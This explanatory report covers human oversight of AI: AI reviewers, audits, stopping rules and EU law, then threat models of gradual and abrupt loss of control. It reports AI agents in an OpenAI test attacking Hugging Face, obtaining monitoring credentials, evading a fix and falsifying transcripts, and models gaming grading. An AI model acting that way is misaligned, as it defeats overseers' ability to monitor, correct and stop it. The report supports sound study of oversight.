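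In a trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the amount of reading radiologists did fell by 44 per cent, according to ecancer (2026). The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI sorting the images and how much from it marking them.

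A radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial supports removing a second reading but not removing people altogether. It also had three advantages that are rare elsewhere:

- **Known outcomes.** A missed cancer usually comes to light later, so the researchers could count what each group had missed. An insurer may never learn that it paid a false claim.
- **A stable task.** Radiologists asked the same question of the same kind of image throughout. Companies keep giving their agents new tasks and often replace the model within months.
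- **A measured error rate.** The researchers compared the new method with the old one before anyone relied on it. Few companies know how many errors their reviewers missed before they automated.

Nobody was trying to make a cancer look harmless, either. Fraudsters would study which claims the software rated as low risk and imitate them.

### AI that reviews AI

An AI reviewer can check every decision and send the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose the company's AI reviewer flags 70 per cent of the 1,000 errors and 1 per cent of the correct decisions. It then sends people about 1,700 cases a day, well within their capacity of 4,000. If people recognise 70 per cent of the errors in these cases and use their remaining time for random checks, about 505 errors get through each day instead of 972.

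Suppose the reviewer is a copy of the model that made the decisions, and flags only 30 per cent of the errors because it has the same blind spots. About 777 errors would then pass review. The company might not notice, because the number of flagged errors would also fall if the system were making fewer errors.

Automated checks have so far shown promise against obvious dangers. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands that most human testers approved. OpenAI has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission. In preliminary experiments, that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined from the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI already knew those runs had gone wrong, and the experiments don't show how many harmless actions the model would have stopped.

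The information an AI reviewer receives about the work can also affect how well it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer received an exaggerated account of its drafter's reliability. The reviewer saved time but let wrong figures reach the client. This resembles automation bias in people, but it is only one experiment.

Faster review may also encourage people to generate more material. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that better models can help researchers check results, but can also produce more connected material and lead researchers into fields they don't know well. The share of work that people can check might then fall even though each check takes less time.

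Someone still has to check the AI reviewer, as Naito objects, but testing it takes much less work than repeating all its reviews. If the reviewer catches all 300 planted errors, the rule of three puts its miss rate for errors of that kind below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of error, and staff can plant only the errors they think of.

### Helping reviewers catch more

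*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A better interface can help most with access to information, but more information does not always help. Ben Green's review of earlier studies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that explanations often failed to improve people's use of algorithmic advice and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's answer worked better.

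Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An organisation that wants a high catch rate therefore has to keep the time per case from shrinking when volume rises. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and giving them enough practice to keep their skills. These ideas come mostly from older research on automation, and it is still unclear how well they work for people who supervise AI agents.

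For AI companies, Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether anyone understands the work that the company has accepted from its agents. An audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study its code and records.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.
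3. Those people explain, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail.
4. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until someone can.

Repeated failures would suspend a team's right to release anything. The audit does not cover why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody could fully explain that.

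A small number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a company's staff did not understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one example. If the share were 5 per cent, the same chance would take 90 audits. Auditors who looked for warning signs, such as a sudden fall in review comments, would probably need fewer.

No AI company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. An auditor who depends on the company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. Understanding a piece of work also doesn't guarantee that it is correct, since programmers write bugs even in code they understand. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make staff check more carefully, but in the earlier experiment with airline pilots, making people accountable had no significant effect.

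### Alarms that lead to a stop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring software finds worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. When OpenAI published the plan, it was still building software to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

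The most important change is that staff who are unsure would need a reason to continue a test, rather than a reason to stop it. On 27 June, staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let the test continue. The new rule addresses that failure to act on a warning, which faster detection alone would not do.

The plan allows up to an hour between the software's finding and the pause. That is much less than the five and a half hours it took on 19 July, but the PaperCut attacker took full control of one network in five minutes. When harm can happen that fast, software has to enforce a limit without waiting for a person, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading.

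False alarms could also weaken the stopping rule. If the software monitors 50,000 runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert in one out of 10,000, staff would have to disprove five false alarms a day. A research team that keeps losing work to pauses may press for a less sensitive monitor. Agents might also disable the monitor, since on 19 July they obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask any company with a stopping rule to show that it has used the rule or tested it in front of independent observers.

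### Two clocks

Oversight can also fall behind over months, if an AI company builds new models faster than anyone can assess them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two figures for every new generation of models. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review, after deciding in advance what the review will cover.

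Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and one team needs three months to review each. After a year, the company has built six models and the team has reviewed three. These figures do not prove that the company has lost control, because it could hire a second team. Rosenbacke and colleagues see no natural threshold at which a review takes too long. They care more about *review debt*, meaning unresolved questions about one model that the company carries into the next. They want each company to state in advance what it must finish before it takes the next important step.

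A company could cheat by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions. To prevent this, an outside supervisor would eventually keep both clocks and examine the raw records. Until then, a company could publish its own figures, but nothing would force it to wait if they looked bad. The figures also don't measure the quality of a review, since a team can spend three months on one and still miss the main danger.

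### Making mistakes cheaper

A delay between a decision and its effect gives people time to find errors before they do harm. If the insurer in the earlier example had held payments to new claimants for seven days, it would still have had the $4.5 million when its analyst noticed the false claims. Honest claimants would also have waited a week, which may be acceptable for a routine refund but not for a payment someone needs to buy medicine.

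A delay is useless if nobody checks the decision during it. A seven-day delay doesn't stop an error that people take three weeks to notice. The delay has to be longer than people usually take to notice an error, so better alarms make shorter delays possible.

Reversal works best for things an organisation can fully restore, such as a database with a recent backup. It works less well for harm to people. Refunds, for example, could not undo the distress Robodebt caused. Some technical decisions are also final. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions exists only if someone can prevent the action.

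### Can the law require good oversight?

The European Union's main attempt to keep oversight from falling behind is Article 14 of its AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*). It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

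Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Green objects that laws of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that they require people to do something that most evidence suggests people can't. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but mainly to detain people the algorithm would have released.

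Green also argues that a human overseer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong face-recognition match, the police chief blamed careless investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

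Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He does not want to remove people from decisions. He accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it could solve the problem. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

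Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, share many of these concerns and concede that effective oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. They propose dividing the work among people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. For example, someone has to compare thousands of loan decisions to tell whether a system treats women unfairly, because a single refusal doesn't show it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

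*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defends Article 14 on similar grounds. An older European data-protection rule restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which may encourage companies to add a person who approves everything. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a person who can watch and intervene may protect people better than one who signs each decision. But it is hard to decide what counts as effective, because Article 14 sets no maximum caseload, minimum review time or required catch rate.

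The mammography trial shows that people and AI can do better together than people alone, which contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Green. But the trial also tested the arrangement before anyone relied on it, as Green asks governments to do. A regulator could apply the same principle to Article 14 by asking companies to run the planted-error test described earlier and report what share of the errors their reviewers catch.

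## Could these failures add up to a lasting loss of control?

Most of the failures described so far ended with people back in control. Knight Capital's staff stopped their software after 45 minutes, Australia cancelled the debts it had unlawfully claimed, and OpenAI shut down the test whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A loss of control lasts only if something also prevents people from regaining control.

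Recovery takes people who understand the fault, tools that still work, and some way to manage in the meantime. After the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, technicians soon knew the cause and had other computers to work with, and some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand.

Errors that are easy to repair one at a time may overwhelm people when many happen at once. Suppose a repair team can restore 50 systems a day. If a fault disables 100 systems, the team needs two days. If 20,000 systems share a flaw and fail together, the team needs 400 days, even though each repair is just as simple. If the team's own tools run on the same flawed model, the team may be unable to start.

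Three well-known accounts describe how a whole society could gradually lose the ability to recover.

### Targets that people can no longer correct

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI from human feedback, begins with the difference between what is easy to measure and what matters. A police force can count reported crimes, but it cannot easily count the crimes it has prevented. Trial and error will find ways to reduce the number of reports, and some of them, such as hiding complaints, do nothing about crime. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, develops this into a slow decline:

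1. Machine learning makes institutions much better at reaching measurable targets.
2. The targets drift away from what people want. For a while, people notice and correct them.
3. The systems become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, so people use more AI to do it. That AI also pursues measurable targets.
4. Human attempts to change course stop working, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

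Christiano also describes an abrupt ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well in training is a good way to gain it. Such systems would be useful and look harmless as long as people could replace them. Eventually society might depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures, leaving people with systems they could not remove.

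People might get little warning of a lasting loss of control. Christiano points out that if they repair small failures well, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would persuade them to pay for stronger protection.

### Competition that no single company can leave

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "production web". Companies adopt software that can manage their staff. The most automated ones negotiate and deliver fastest, so the others copy them or fail. Automated mining, building and energy companies begin to supply each other without any human input. Their goods are cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that they harm anyone. By the time people agree that the companies are using up land and water that humans need, people rely on them for food and power and cannot stop them.

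Critch varies the details to show that they matter little. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones relax theirs. The result is the same each time. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues whichever company or government takes each step. Shutting down one company would not end it, because a competitor would take over the business.

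He writes that such processes can arise "irrespective of the speed" of those involved. The first versions of the story unfold over years. In a faster version, which he calls a flash economy, self-running trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and are covering the planet with factories in the second year.

Critch and Russell (2023) give a later version in *TASRA* in which people might still stop the production web, but even in the best case, the shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. They compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food, and end up guarding the tree.

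The least convincing part of the story is that every government fails to act for years while it still easily could. Competing stock exchanges accepted common circuit breakers, and trading firms accepted limits that also bound their rivals. But a regulator had authority over that whole market, whereas a production web could move to whichever country had the loosest rules.

### When institutions stop needing people

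Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. Their argument requires no deceptive or power-seeking AI, and has six steps:

1. These systems broadly serve human interests at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
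3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and new laws can then favour more automation.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests, people may permanently lose their influence over them.

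The argument depends most on the claim about labour. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If automated companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, neither a general strike nor a mutiny would threaten the government. People could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring the result.

Nobody has seen a state like this, so the claim is hard to test. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its voters, so large revenues from other sources don't necessarily make a state indifferent to its citizens. However, the government also depends on Norwegians to serve as its officials, soldiers and police.

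### How much depends on speed?

| Account | What speed contributes | What makes the loss lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Fast progress leaves less time to correct mistakes, and the final cascade is quick | Dependence on systems that people can't correct or replace |
| Critch | Faster companies take business from slower ones | Competition, followed by dependence for basic needs |
| Kulveit and colleagues | It is one of several reasons to replace people | Institutions that can run without people |

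None of these accounts requires decisions to arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Christiano thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast, but he would worry even if people had several years to respond.

A review backlog alone would therefore not cause a lasting loss of control. Suppose the hypothetical insurer discovers that its agents are unsafe. If it still employs enough trained claims staff, it can turn the agents off and pay claims slowly for a few months. If it dismissed those staff five years ago, and hospitals now count on payment within a day, it can still turn the agents off, but doing so would bankrupt hospitals. A regulator could measure this dependence by asking a company to run without its agents for a day and recording what the company could not do.

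Review backlogs can still contribute to a lasting loss of control. A company that trusts its agents because it has no time to check them may also see no reason to keep people who can do the work by hand.

### How the three links could reinforce each other

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that separate harms from AI could together do much more damage than the sum of their individual effects, because some of them reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. Cyberattacks use up money and staff, much as Covid left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. A long series of disasters can exhaust people, so institutions make poor use of the resources they still have.

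The insurer is a small-scale example of how this could happen. Its 30 reviewers normally examine 1,200 claims a day, at 12 minutes each. After an attack, ten of them leave to investigate it, and the other 20 have to add a five-minute call to every review because of the forged letters. Those 20 can examine about 565 claims a day, while the agents still settle 60,000, so the share that people review falls from 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Random sampling then takes about twice as long to reveal a new fault, including one that the next attacker is exploiting.

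Whether this spiral stops depends on how much extra work each lost hour creates. Let g be the number of further reviewer hours that the company loses, through new attacks and errors, for every hour it has already lost. The total loss from one hour is then

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) hours, if g is less than 1

One lost hour eventually grows to two if g is 0.5 and to ten if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the losses keep growing until something outside the loop stops them, such as an order to suspend payments. Nobody has measured g for a real organisation, and it would probably change as the company called in help or its staff grew tired.

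One failure can also make another less likely. A large attack may overload reviewers, but it also alerts them to a problem. Bales acknowledges that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He concentrates on how things could go badly and mostly sets aside the ways AI could help defenders, so his argument addresses whether a bad outcome is plausible, not how likely it is.

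### Has any case shown all three links?

No case described so far involves both a review backlog that gives attackers an opening and fabricated content that then delays the response, but four come close in different ways.

| Case | Did decisions outrun review? | Did an attacker exploit the delay? | Did fabricated content delay the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Yes | Partly. A trader placed orders he intended to cancel, but his effect is disputed | No evidence of it |
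| Arup fraud, 2024 | No. An employee made the transfers | Yes, before the employee contacted head office | Yes. Deepfakes on a video call overcame the employee's suspicion |
| PaperCut attacks, 2026 | Partly. Organisations had not installed a patch | Yes | No evidence of it |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Partly. Agents wrote more than people could read, but staff had understood an earlier alarm | Yes, though the attackers were AI agents that no person had directed | Agents falsified some transcripts, but nothing suggests that this delayed the shutdown |

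The Hugging Face attack had elements of all three links, but they did not cause one another. OpenAI's staff misjudged an alarm they had time to investigate.

### Why it matters whether the links are independent

People often estimate the risk of a chain of failures by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. This gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from data.

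Suppose that in any year a country has a 30 per cent chance of a serious review backlog, a 20 per cent chance of a major attack that exploits slow detection, and a 10 per cent chance that fabricated content seriously delays an emergency response. These overall chances are the same in every row.

| Assumption | Chance of a backlog | Chance of an attack, given a backlog | Chance of a delay from fabricated content, given both | Chance of all three |
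|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Each failure makes the next more likely | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| Each failure makes people more careful | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.15% |

The highest result is 40 times the lowest, although each individual failure is equally common throughout. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one such event over ten years would be about 6 per cent in the first row and 46 per cent in the second. Researchers would need to know how often the failures happen together to resolve this difference, because better estimates of how often each one happens would not resolve it.

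Even if all three happened, people might still recover. The second row would imply a lasting loss of control about once in 17,000 years if people failed to recover from one such event in a thousand, or about once in 170 years if they failed to recover from one in ten. There is no data on this fraction either, and it probably depends on how well people could manage without the failed systems.

### The case for expecting recovery

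Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will soon escape human control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful tool whose effects will resemble those of earlier technologies. They call this the median outcome, give no probability for it, and concede that they cannot be certain.

Much of their argument rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's large effects to take decades. Electric motors are a precedent. Factories began to install them in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, such changes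 depend on people and institutions, so buying more computer chips cannot do much to speed them up.

If adoption is slow, people have time to learn from visible failures. After the Flash Crash, regulators added price limits for individual shares. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its permit to operate in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business. Customers, courts and regulators punish failures they can see, which gives companies a reason to keep their systems under control.

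Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable AI would make things worse. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that restricting who can have powerful AI relies on a single point of control, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They also predict that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

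A different objection, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that the accounts of gradual failure, including Kulveit and colleagues', describe many ways one harm strengthens another but hardly any ways people push back. He thinks it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without noticing or organising against it. Workers, voters and governments have changed the course of earlier technologies.

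But Jedlička does not expect the opposition to be orderly. Fear of a coming superintelligence could cause serious conflict before any such system exists, which he calls a *social singularity*. Bank runs work similarly, because customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Christiano also expected popular demands for reform, but thought most would be poorly directed.

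### Where the record of recovery falls short

Banks still reserve autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but adoption has been faster elsewhere. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing hardly any of the merged code to writing most of it in about 15 months. Chan and colleagues point out that if automation speeds up AI research, each decision about a new model may have higher stakes, while the institutions that must respond may be no faster than before. They add that rapid progress could prompt governments to act.

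*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies, because gradual change can still produce a new kind of outcome. The objection is sound, but it does not show that AI will become uncontrollable.

People also have to notice failures to learn from them. Many of the programmers who tested a coding agent were confident in code that contained a silent defect. An institution could likewise drift away from what people want while every number on its reports improved.

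Past recoveries are limited evidence that future failures will be recoverable. If 30 serious incidents have all ended in recovery, the chance that the next one will not could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit assumes that the next incident resembles the earlier ones. In addition, any society that still controls its future will have no permanent loss in its record, however great the danger it faces.

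The systems in past recoveries were less capable than their overseers, at least at avoiding correction. Knight's software did not hide its orders, and Robodebt's formula did not change when a tribunal ruled against it. Christiano argues that people can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they have an "epistemic advantage", meaning they can outthink the systems and see through their behaviour. If people rely on other AI systems to do the suppressing, training may push those systems to seek influence too.

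The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's first repair, which gave a limited preview of what a lasting loss of control could look like. OpenAI's staff still ended the attack because they controlled the computers the agents ran on.

That outcome suggests that overseers don't need to be more capable than a system in every respect. An auditor can catch a smarter fraudster by using bank records the fraudster cannot alter. Chan and colleagues note that companies can monitor AI agents continuously, which employees would not accept. This advantage disappears if agents can alter the records, or if shutting the agents down would do too much harm.

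Bales argues that an AI takeover would be easier in a society where AI already made most of the important decisions, because the systems would need less skill and take smaller risks. Dependence therefore matters for active loss of control too. A company that keeps independent records, trained staff and a workable way to operate without AI is harder to take over, even for a system that is better than its staff at most tasks.

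The outcome could also fall between full recovery and permanent loss of control. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, warns that disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent problem, with damage spreading from one system to others. A country could then remain in control but still lose much of the benefit of AI to accidents, misuse and repairs.

### What experts currently conclude

The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. The report appeared in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its account of what AI systems can do is already out of date.

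METR published a narrower assessment in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

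METR's reason matters as much as its conclusion. Safety that comes from limited capability shrinks as models improve, unless safeguards improve too.

Christiano gave a much more alarming forecast at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He made a similar argument in 2019, but with a much longer timescale. METR was judging one company's models in July, not what models might do by 2029, so its judgement and Christiano's forecast don't contradict each other. Narayanan thinks that society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track. No lasting loss of control has happened, so none of these judgements comes from a count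 of past cases.

Stix and colleagues estimated how bad a loss of control could be, but not how likely. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

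They scored each scenario from 0 to 100 for severity, using a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, $550 trillion, represents extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of control scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. A scenario that costs ten times as much as another scores only about seven points more, so small differences in score can represent very large differences in harm.

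Stix and colleagues also scored persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it begins. They had too little information to estimate this separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both scores, reasoning that harm which is harder to stop usually lasts longer and costs more. As a result, the scores cannot be used to tell a costly disaster that ends in a week from a cheaper one that never ends. Gradual disempowerment, which they left out, could be the second kind. In Christiano's and Critch's stories, people grow richer for a while as they lose control.

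The mix of scenarios is also a poor guide to which outcomes are most probable. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its harm is easier to calculate. They do predict that competition and economic pressure will probably lead society into a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have enough capability, access and permission for a single misaligned or faulty one to cause a loss of control. People would then have to prevent that indefinitely by limiting what systems may do, monitoring them closely and preparing emergency plans.
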